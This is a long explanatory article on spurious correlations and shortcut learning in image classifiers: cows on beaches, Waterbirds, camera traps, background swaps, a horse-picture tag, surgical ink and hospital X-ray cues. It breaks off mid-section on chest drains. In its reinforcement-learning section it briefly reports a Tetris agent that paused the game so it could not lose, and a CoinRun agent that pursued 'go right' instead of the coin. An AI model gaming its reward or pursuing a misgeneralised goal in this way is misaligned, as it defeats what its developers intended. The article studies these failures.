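# Spurious correlations in image classifiers, the cow on the beach, and the same failure in reinforcement learning

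## What is a spurious correlation, and how do classifiers and agents learn?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between some property of the input and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. In the standard example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a program that learns from photographs can find most cows by finding grass, and may then miss a cow on a beach. Programs that learn by trial and error to play a game or steer a robot can likewise learn to rely on something that merely accompanied success during training.

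### Training by average error

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are formulas with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A network learns from examples rather than from a written description of a cow. Developers collect a training set of images, label each one correctly, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters in many small steps until the network's answers match the labels.

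Agreement needs a measure. For each image a loss function gives a number that is small when the network assigns a high probability to the right label and large when it assigns a low one. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

L = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f the network, ℓ the loss function and n the number of images. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe it as standard.

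The formula contains only images and labels. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that a network learning to tell waterbirds from landbirds receives no information about what defines either. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use, such as the shape of an animal or the colour of the ground, and any feature that helps to predict the label can lower the average loss. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) write in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data".

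Infinitely many functions fit every example in a fixed training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds. Bell and Wang (2024) argue in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that the problem arises because the data fit many functions besides the one the developer has in mind, and the difference shows up only on unusual inputs.

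### A thousand cows and camels

Arjovsky and colleagues made the cow famous with a thought experiment inspired by an earlier paper on photographs of cows in unusual places. Suppose a network learns from pictures of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. It can reduce its training error with a simple shortcut, labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

In an invented dataset, 475 of 500 cows stand on grass and 25 on sand, while 475 of 500 camels stand on sand and 25 on grass. A classifier could use only the ground, labeling any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel. It could instead use only the animal's shape, which would mislabel 8% of the images on either ground because some animals are far away or half hidden.

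| Group | Images | Ground rule: correct | Shape rule: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| All images | 1,000 | 950 | 920 |

The ground rule classifies 950 of the 1,000 images correctly but gets all 25 cows on sand wrong, a failure that its average accuracy of 95% does not reveal. That average is three percentage points higher than the shape rule's, so a procedure that compares the two by average error will choose the ground rule.

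Each row of the table is what researchers call a group, the set of all examples that share a label and a spurious feature, such as cows on sand. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It is 0% for the ground rule and 92% for the shape rule, which reverses their ranking.

A real network can also use the ground for the 950 easy images and memorise the other 50, which gives a perfect score on the training set but doesn't help with the next cow on sand. Sagawa and colleagues found something similar with Waterbirds, a dataset they built by placing photographs of birds in front of land or water backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 showed waterbirds on land. A standard network classified every training image correctly, but on new images its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. A network that used only the background would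 have scored zero in that group, so this one had evidently learned something about birds as well.

The usual test would not reveal the problem in the cow example. Developers hold back a random sample of images and test on those, but a random sample has roughly the same proportions as the whole collection, so about 95% of the held-back cows also stand on grass and the ground rule scores 95% again. The failure appears only under a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is tested or used in. In a collection where half of each species stands on grass and half on sand, the ground rule's score drops to 50%. If the original proportions are reversed, it drops to 5%. The shape rule scores 92% in both cases, as long as the animals are no harder to make out.

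### What makes a correlation spurious

In the example, the shape of the cow is a core feature because it makes the answer right. The grass is a spurious feature because it merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. Singla and Feizi (2021) define the terms similarly in *Salient ImageNet*. For them, core features are always part of the object, while spurious features, such as fingers in pictures of sticking plasters, are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it.

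The word "spurious" comes from statistics, where it means that neither of two correlated things causes the other. Machine-learning researchers rarely use it that strictly. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it doesn't hold in new data. Relevance to the task was a criterion in 104 papers, and a paper could count in more than one category.

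A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not the other. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated because the phase of the moon affects both. A statistician would call that link spurious, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well because the link persists. A classifier needs links that last, so Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when "we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it did in the past.

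That leaves much to judgement. Bell and Wang note that no correlation survives every conceivable change in the data. "In general" therefore always means across some range of situations that a developer cares about, and papers often don't specify that range. Which feature is spurious also depends on the task. If the aim were to classify photographs by habitat, the grass would be the core feature and the cow would be the spurious one. Using the background isn't always a fault, since people use context too. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) call a spurious feature "harmful" only if it is enough to trigger a label when the object is missing from the picture.

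Some spurious correlations exist in the world itself. Cows spend most of their time on grass, so even a representative sample of the world's cows would contain the link. Steinmann and colleagues call such correlations world-induced. Others are sampling-induced, which means they exist only because of how someone gathered the data. If every waterbird picture in a collection carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, the signature predicts the label perfectly, although it has nothing to do with birds.

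Steinmann and colleagues object to definitions of spurious correlation that exclude perfect correlations, and the cow and camel example suggests they are right. If all 500 cows had stood on grass and all 500 camels on sand, the ground rule would have classified all 1,000 training images correctly, and the training set would have contained no evidence against it. The 25 cows on sand provide at least some evidence that grass and cows are different things.

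### Shortcuts

A rule such as "grass means cow" is a shortcut, a learned rule that relies on a spurious feature and works until the correlation breaks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues did much to popularize the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), where they used it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They argued that many separate failures of neural networks, in vision, language and hiring software, were all examples of shortcut learning.

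In one demonstration, a simple three-layer network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions no longer matched the categories, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were, not what they looked like.

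At least three rules solve the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule a network learned, because all three work on those pictures. People assume that shape is the intended rule, but that assumption is not in the data, and Geirhos and colleagues say a network could not infer it from them. Telling the rules apart requires a test that breaks the link between one feature and the label at a time. For instance, if the size of the objects were randomised, a network that counts pixels would make mistakes.

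A shortcut differs from overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on any new ones. Testing on held-back images from the same source exposes overfitting, but a shortcut passes that test and so can go unnoticed until the model is in use. The network that memorised 50 awkward animals has both faults, since the memorising is overfitting and its rule about the ground is a shortcut.

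Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues repeat an anecdote that the researcher Nicholas Rawlins told one of them, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of paint. Rats have crude colour vision at best, and these were smelling the paint. The ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. Geirhos and colleagues conclude from such cases that we should not credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score just as well.

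### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent acts in an environment (such as a video game, a maze or a simulated factory) and is trained to collect reward rather than to predict labels. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen, and chooses an action, such as a jump or a step to the left. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number and is often zero. The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing actions from what it observes. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end point, such as the exit of the maze.

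The observation may leave out a lot. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an image of a door, which could match many places in a building, each requiring a different action. The agent's actions also affect what happens next, so its policy helps determine which observations it learns from, whereas a classifier has no influence on its training images.

What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

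G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which makes the quicker route slightly better. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, averaged over the starting situations. Because this is again an average, a situation that rarely occurs in training has little effect on it.

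Rewards can be rare, so an agent that reaches the exit after 200 actions needs a way to tell which of them helped. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) explains that many methods therefore use two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) describes a version in which both parts belong to one neural network, which outputs a probability for each available action and a single number for the value of the current state.

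The critic's predictions give the actor feedback long before the episode ends. Suppose the critic estimates an expected return of 0.5 when the agent stands in front of a pit. The agent jumps, lands safely and collects no reward, and the critic's estimate is now 0.7. With γ = 0.99, the result is better than predicted, by a margin of 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.5, or about 0.19. Training then makes a jump more probable in similar situations and raises the critic's estimate for the edge of the pit. A negative difference would have the opposite effect. Millions of these corrections shape both the policy and the critic's predictions.

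Some failures of this process come from a badly chosen reward. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris and learned to pause the game so that it could not lose. But even a reward given for exactly the right thing is ambiguous in the same way as a label. The label "cow" applies to a whole image, grass included, and a reward arrives when many things are true at once, without identifying which of them earned it. *CoinRun* (2023) observes that if a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a level, "get the coin" and "go to the right" are equivalent as reward functions on those levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels, and it generally ignored the coin once they had moved it.

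## Do image classifiers really fail to see a cow on a beach?

Sometimes they do. Classifiers make more mistakes when an animal is somewhere unusual, but they still name it correctly more often than not. In a controlled test from 2020, a standard network recognised about nine in ten objects on backgrounds typical of their class, and about three in four on random backgrounds. The evidence for the famous cow example is much weaker, consisting of three photographs near the front of a paper about wildlife cameras.

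### Three photographs

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran the photographs through Clarifai, a commercial service that labels pictures and gives each label a confidence between 0 and 1. They printed the five highest-scoring labels for each picture.

| Photograph | Labels for the animal | Labels for the scene | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in an Alpine pasture | cow (0.99), mammal (0.98) | grass and pasture (both 0.99) | no person (0.98) |
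| First seaside picture | none | water (0.98); seashore, beach and outdoors (all 0.97) | no person (0.99) |
| Second seaside picture | mammal (0.96) | beach and water (both 0.94) | no person (0.97), two (0.94) |

The caption describes the cow as undetected in the first seaside picture and poorly classified in the second. The printed labels support a slightly weaker claim, because several labels can score close to 1 at once, and a label outside the top five may still have a high score. "Cow" could have scored as much as 0.97 in the first seaside picture and 0.94 in the second, where "mammal" was second on the list.

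The figure shows that a commercial system in 2018 could rank "cow" first for a cow in a pasture and leave it out of the top five for cows by the sea, but it doesn't show why. The three pictures are of different scenes, so the animal's size, its pose and the light may have changed along with the ground. Clarifai's training images are also unknown, and if they included plenty of cows on beaches, something other than a spurious correlation with grass would have to explain the result. Three illustrative pictures also can't provide a failure rate.

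Beery and colleagues cited the figure only to illustrate their remark that vision algorithms, "anecdotally", generalise poorly from one dataset to another. They then built an experiment to measure the problem.

### Twenty camera sites

The experiment's images came from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when triggered by heat or motion. A camera trap never moves, so its background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. Experts had sorted these into 15 animal classes, some for single species, such as coyotes, and others for broader groups, such as birds, plus a class for empty frames.

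Nine randomly chosen sites were used only for testing, and one more was used for tuning. At the other ten sites, the network trained on 13,553 images from even-numbered days and was tested on images from odd-numbered days, to see how it did in places it had already seen. Alternating the days kept the seasons balanced between the two sets. The network was Inception-v3, a standard design at the time, already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

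| Share of wrong answers | Familiar sites | New sites | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points |
| Images cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points |
| Cropped, any frame of a burst correct | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.5 points |

These figures exclude the empty frames. The cameras shoot bursts of up to five frames, and the last row counts a burst as correct if the network got at least one frame right.

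On whole images, the error more than doubled at new sites. Reliance on backgrounds could well explain this. If one camera mostly photographs coyotes, a network can learn to label an image "coyote" based on the rocks and bushes in that camera's view, which doesn't help at other sites.

Cropping each image to a rectangle around the animal tests this explanation by removing most of the background. It shrank the gap between the error rates at familiar and new sites from 22.0 to 11.4 points. If background were the whole cause, the gap should have nearly closed, but the error rate at new sites was still 2.4 times the rate at familiar ones, a larger ratio than before cropping.

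Even the smaller gap in percentage points is hard to attribute to the background alone. Inception-v3 received every picture at 299 by 299 pixels, so cropping also made the animal larger and easier to recognise. Cropping helped everywhere, and it cut the error at familiar sites by more than half.

Camera sites differ in more than background. Some cameras use infrared light and others a white flash. A camera's height and angle affect which views of an animal it records, and its surroundings affect the light. Among the failures on cropped images, the network took a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84, and in another burst it labelled a bobcat as a cat in all three frames. Neither mistake has much to do with the ground. But a rectangle around an animal still includes some ground between and beside its legs, so background may also account for part of the remaining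 gap. The experiment measured what happens when a classifier moves to a new place, as it was meant to, and Beery and colleagues counted both background and lighting as part of a new environment.

They also checked other explanations. The overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new sites, so a different mix probably wasn't the cause. More pictures from the same sites helped only a little. In a supplementary run on cropped images, using all the training images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new sites from 80.6% to 83.4%. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected the gap between familiar and new sites to narrow with many more than ten. They estimated that a classifier needed 10,000 training examples to reach the same error rate at new sites that it reached at familiar sites with about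 500.

A second experiment suggests that the drop at new sites was not mainly due to harder pictures. The network only had to find the animals and draw boxes around them. On a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding every animal and penalises false alarms, one network scored 77.1 at familiar sites and 70.2 at new ones. When it could use its most confident frame from each burst of pictures, the scores were 84.8 and 84.1. Given a burst, then, animals at the new sites were almost as easy to find as those at familiar sites, although they were harder to name.

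Builders of wildlife systems have used that difference. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a two-step system in which a general detector finds the animal and a regional classifier identifies the species from the cropped image, and notes that crops give better species accuracy than whole images. Other projects have also seen the drop at new sites. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a model trained on US images that was 81.8% accurate on Canadian images of the same species, and a project in Gabon that reached 90% accuracy at 227 camera stations held out of training.

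In the 2018 experiment, the network correctly named 80% of the animals in cropped images, among 15 classes, at sites it had never seen. It could not have done this without learning something about the animals. Later descriptions of the experiment often omit this result. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) attributes the drop at new sites largely to the repeated backgrounds of fixed cameras. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* goes further and says the model associates species with a site's scenery and light "rather than with the animals themselves".

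### The same object on another background

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) isolated the effect of the background by keeping the object in ImageNet photographs and changing only what lay behind it. The researchers merged ImageNet's narrow categories into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images in each. They then used an algorithm called GrabCut to cut the object out of each picture.

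The new backgrounds came from other photographs in the collection. Xiao and colleagues removed the object from each and covered the hole with copies of a strip from the rest of the picture. They avoided using neural networks to fill the holes, because a network might have learned that flowers usually have insects on them and painted in another insect.

The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 classifiers on each version of the test images. The first was trained on ordinary photographs and the second on about four times as many. The third was trained on as many pictures as the first, but with every object pasted onto a background from a random class. Random guessing would score 11%.

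| Test images | Ordinary photographs | Four times as many | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 96.3% | 73.2% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% | 71.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong class | 48.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% | 74.9% |
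| Background, object's outline filled with black | 42.2% | 55.8% | 26.7% |
| Background, black box over the object | 32.9% | 34.0% | 15.3% |
| Background only, hole covered with a strip | 40.5% | 43.6% | 14.6% |

The second and third rows differ in whether the background matches the object's class. Images in both rows were cut and pasted, which leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene that reduce accuracy by themselves. Because both rows have this damage, comparing them shows the effect of the background. Without the match, accuracy fell by 20 points for the first network and 14 for the second, whose share of wrong answers rose from about 10% to about 24%.

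The third network, trained on images with no link between object and background, provides the best evidence about the cause. Its accuracy was almost the same whether the background matched the object, varied at random or always pointed to the wrong class. The other two networks therefore depended on background because of the correlation in their training data.

The third network scored 73.2% on the original photographs, while the first scored 86.0%. Training on pasted pictures, rather than ignoring the background, probably caused most of this gap. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects pasted onto matching backgrounds, and it scored only 75.0% on the originals, although it could use the backgrounds.

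The first two networks reached about 40% accuracy from backgrounds alone, well above chance. A little of this came from a flaw in the design, because the size of the covered area indicates the size of the object, and a vehicle tends to fill more of a picture than an insect does. A network trained only on objects against black reached about 23% on the pictures without objects.

Xiao and colleagues then checked the results image by image. For about 35% of the test images, a network trained on ordinary photographs gave the right answer on the full picture and a wrong one after the background was replaced with a random one. Pasting itself caused some of these errors. The original background turned a right answer into a wrong one in only about 3% of cases. Most photographs show things in their usual places, where the scenery helps, so a developer who tests on ordinary photographs will mostly see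 the benefit of relying on the background.

Backgrounds chosen to cause errors had a far larger effect. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network assign the object to the background's class. The most effective insect backgrounds made a network classify up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. The 87.5% is a worst case, since an object counts if even one background in the whole collection causes the error, so it doesn't measure how often animals go unrecognised outside their habitat.

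The accuracy lost to mismatched backgrounds also varied between networks. It ranged from about 13 to 22 points among those trained on the nine broad classes, and from 6 to 14 points among those trained on all of ImageNet, which has much finer categories. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the finer categories or the larger number of images explained the difference, but when they varied each separately, neither explained much of it. More accurate networks were better at guessing the class from the background alone, yet they lost less accuracy when the background was misleading.

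### Birds on water and dogs in snow

In ImageNet, how strongly objects correlate with scenery depends on the photographs people happened to take. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues set the correlation themselves. They started with bird photographs in which annotators had marked the exact pixels of each bird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, got the label "waterbird", and all other species got "landbird". The researchers cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water scene (an ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (a bamboo or broadleaf forest).

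In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The test set puts half of each kind of bird on each background, so it has enough unusual pictures to measure accuracy on them reliably. Sagawa and colleagues calculated average accuracy by weighting the four combinations of bird and background by their shares of the training set. The 97.3% average for ordinary training therefore assumes that the correlation still holds, while the 60.0% for the worst group doesn't depend on the weighting.

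That 60.0% depends a good deal on how long the network is trained and how tightly training constrains it. That network was trained for 300 passes through the data, long enough to fit every training image. After a single pass, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the scores of a rule that looks only at the background. With a strong penalty on large parameters, which also kept the network from fitting every image, average accuracy was 95.7% and worst-group accuracy was 21.3%.

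Waterbirds has only two classes and two kinds of scenery, and its birds can look pasted on. Lynch and colleagues wanted more realistic pictures and more classes, so for Spawrious they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. Another model captioned each picture, and they discarded any picture whose caption lacked key words such as "dog".

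In one version, most bulldogs in the training images are in the jungle, most dachshunds in the mountains, most labradors in snow and most corgis in the desert. The proportion is 97% in one half of the training data and 87% in the other, and the remaining dogs of every breed are on a beach. In the test images, the bulldogs are in the mountains, the dachshunds in snow, the labradors in the desert and the corgis in the jungle. None of these combinations occurred in training, where each of these backgrounds was paired with a different breed.

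A ResNet-50 with ordinary training classified 71.3% of these dogs correctly. On new pictures that kept the training pairings of breed and background, every method that Lynch and colleagues tried scored 98% or 99%. The mistakes also depended on the background. A smaller test network most often confused breeds in the way the design predicts, labeling dachshunds in the snow as labradors.

Other versions link each pair of breeds to a pair of settings, then swap the settings between the pairs for the test. Ordinary training scored between 53.1% and 83.8% on these, where guessing would score 25%, so no single figure should be taken as typical. Lynch and colleagues graded combinations of breeds and settings by how badly an ordinarily trained network did on them, but don't explain why some are harder. Still, as with Waterbirds, the 71.3% in the first version is far more than a rule based only on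 scenery would score.

All of these tests used networks that are now several years old. More recently, *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) added a graded scale of mismatch between object and background. Across 35 models, accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower with the least closely related backgrounds than with the most closely related ones.

### How the cow became the standard example

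The cow example became famous more through a chain of citations than through any of these measurements. A year after the three photographs appeared, Arjovsky and colleagues published their thought experiment about cows and camels. They worded it as if they had run the experiment, writing that "we observe" that a trained network fails on cows on sandy beaches, and they cited the 2018 paper alongside it. A hurried reader could easily conclude that somebody had trained the network and that the cited paper gave the results.

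Beery and colleagues did not train a classifier to tell cows from camels, but several later papers describe the experiment as if it had happened. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) credits them with the example and says "it is found" that the trained model relies on pastures and deserts and fails on cows on the beach. A footnote in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) cites them for a camel-and-cow model that does well in training but makes mistakes on cows on sand. Even Bell and Wang, who study how researchers talk about spurious correlations, cite the 2018 paper for training such a classifier, although they mention at one point that they got the story via Arjovsky and colleagues.

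*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that researchers have observed models predicting "camel" for a cow in the desert, and it cites the 2018 paper among other works. Clarifai's printed labels for the seaside cows include water and beach, but not camel.

Other writers exaggerate by drawing too broad a conclusion from the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues write that deep networks do not classify a cow correctly in an unexpected place such as a beach, generalising from two pictures and one commercial product to deep networks as a whole. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reprints the figure to illustrate how poorly networks generalise "compared to humans". The test had no human participants, though few people would have trouble with the pictures. The same text is more careful about the cause, saying only that seaside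 cows were probably rare in the training data.

Geirhos and colleagues pair the cow with the reverse mistake, in which a network might label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Janelle Shane, an optics researcher and humorist, had collected examples of this from Microsoft's Azure image service, which reported sheep in several green landscapes that had none. She also found that the service labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep in somebody's arms as dogs, and goats in trees as birds or possibly giraffes. Her collection is more varied than the three photographs of cows and covers both directions of the error, but it shares their weakness, since people picked the pictures for being funny and nobody outside Microsoft knew what data the service had learned from.

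*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a test called "cows versus camels" that uses only random numbers instead of pictures. One set of numbers stands for the animal and another for the background. The formula multiplies the animal's numbers by 0.01 and the background's by 1, which makes the background signal a hundred times as large as the animal's. The test is mathematically clear, but it assumes that the background signal is stronger, whereas an experiment on photographs would have to find out whether it is. Researchers in reinforcement learning also use the cow as an analogy for agents that learn the wrong goal.

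*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) presents the cow on the beach as a hypothetical example, not a finding, and describes it as in the spirit of the earlier work.

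## Which other misleading cues have image classifiers been found to use?

Researchers have found image classifiers relying on a photographer's tag, surgical ink, a particular hospital's equipment, the treatment for a disease, surface texture, and features correlated with a person's gender. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed only the cue. Two of the most popular stories, about a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow and a tank detector that learned to recognize the weather, don't belong on this list.

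### The tag on the horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers long used to compare programs for recognising 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two such programs in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. One was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edges and patterns in several regions of a picture as a list of numbers and weighs them. They did about equally well on horses, scoring 81.6 and 80.5 on a scale where 100 means that every picture with a horse ranks above every picture without one.

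To find out what lay behind these scores, the researchers drew heat maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. Their method starts with the classifier's score for "horse" and works backwards through the calculation. At each step it divides the score among the inputs according to their contributions, until every pixel p has a share Rₚ. The shares add up to the score f(x) for the image x:

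Σ Rₚ = f(x)

For the neural network, the heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, they highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of use. (ImageNet has a similar flaw, a watermark on many of its pictures of cartons.)

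Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse.

The tag can explain only part of that classifier's success, because most horse pictures had no tag. The researchers grouped the heat maps of all the horse pictures by similarity and found that the classifier also used horses with riders, as well as hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. It recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

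The neural network also relied on a misleading cue. It needed square pictures, so the software filled the borders of the others by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue borders, which the network had learned to associate with aeroplanes. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's answers.

Researchers call such programs Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that people believed could understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans was reading the faces of the people questioning him.

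### Surgical ink

Surgeons often mark a suspicious patch of skin with violet ink before they remove it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink affected a neural network that had approval as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink again. The percentages they reported correspond to these counts:

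| Pictures | Melanomas detected, of 23 | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma, of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 | 3 |

The skin lesions were the same each time, so differences between patients cannot explain the 41 additional false alarms. Heat maps also linked these errors to the ink. Cropped pictures produced even fewer false alarms than pictures that never had ink, possibly because cropping also removed other surroundings that confused the network.

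The network learned from more than 120,000 pictures, and Winkler and colleagues suggested that it may have linked ink to melanoma because ink was more common on the melanomas in that set. That is plausible, but in their experiment they tested the finished network and not its training data.

### Signs of the hospital

An X-ray contains traces of where it was taken, and some hospitals have far more patients with a given disease than others. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana.

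They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The 0.931 is misleading because ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without examining the lungs, would already score 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital system separately, so that identifying the system couldn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The network did no worse in Indiana than it did at either of those systems alone.

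A further experiment showed that the hospital cue could also do harm. The researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each system varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
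| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the better the networks did on X-rays from those hospitals. On X-rays from Indiana, all four networks trained on collections with unequal rates did worse than the one trained on the collection with equal rates. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but one would expect this pattern if the networks had learned to recognise hospitals.

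Another network correctly identified whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai or the NIH more than 99.9% of the time. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Erasing the tokens would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

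Datasets for COVID-19 made the problem worse. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays, but many had taken their positive and negative examples from different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this setup with 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and a large NIH collection of negative ones. Any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on this data lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

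Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the negative X-ray, the new marker multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect.

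They also trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, whose positive and negative examples all came from one region. Those networks did badly on the first collection, which combined the NIH X-rays with positive ones from publications and websites. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that positive and negative X-rays differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. This suggests that careful collection helps, although checking sharpness and contrast would miss other kinds of cue.

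The COVID-19 networks probably did little direct harm. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts Are Bad Even for AI*, DeGrave thought it unlikely that anyone had used them on patients, because doctors relied on laboratory tests. But the work on these networks may have been wasted. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, notes that a review a year into the pandemic found plenty of research but a lack of clinically usable models. The paper names shortcuts as a major reason.

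### Chest drains

Testing at another hospital can expose a cue specific to one hospital, but some cues are the same everywhere. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, often easier than the collapsed lung itself, and it means someone has already made the diagnosis.

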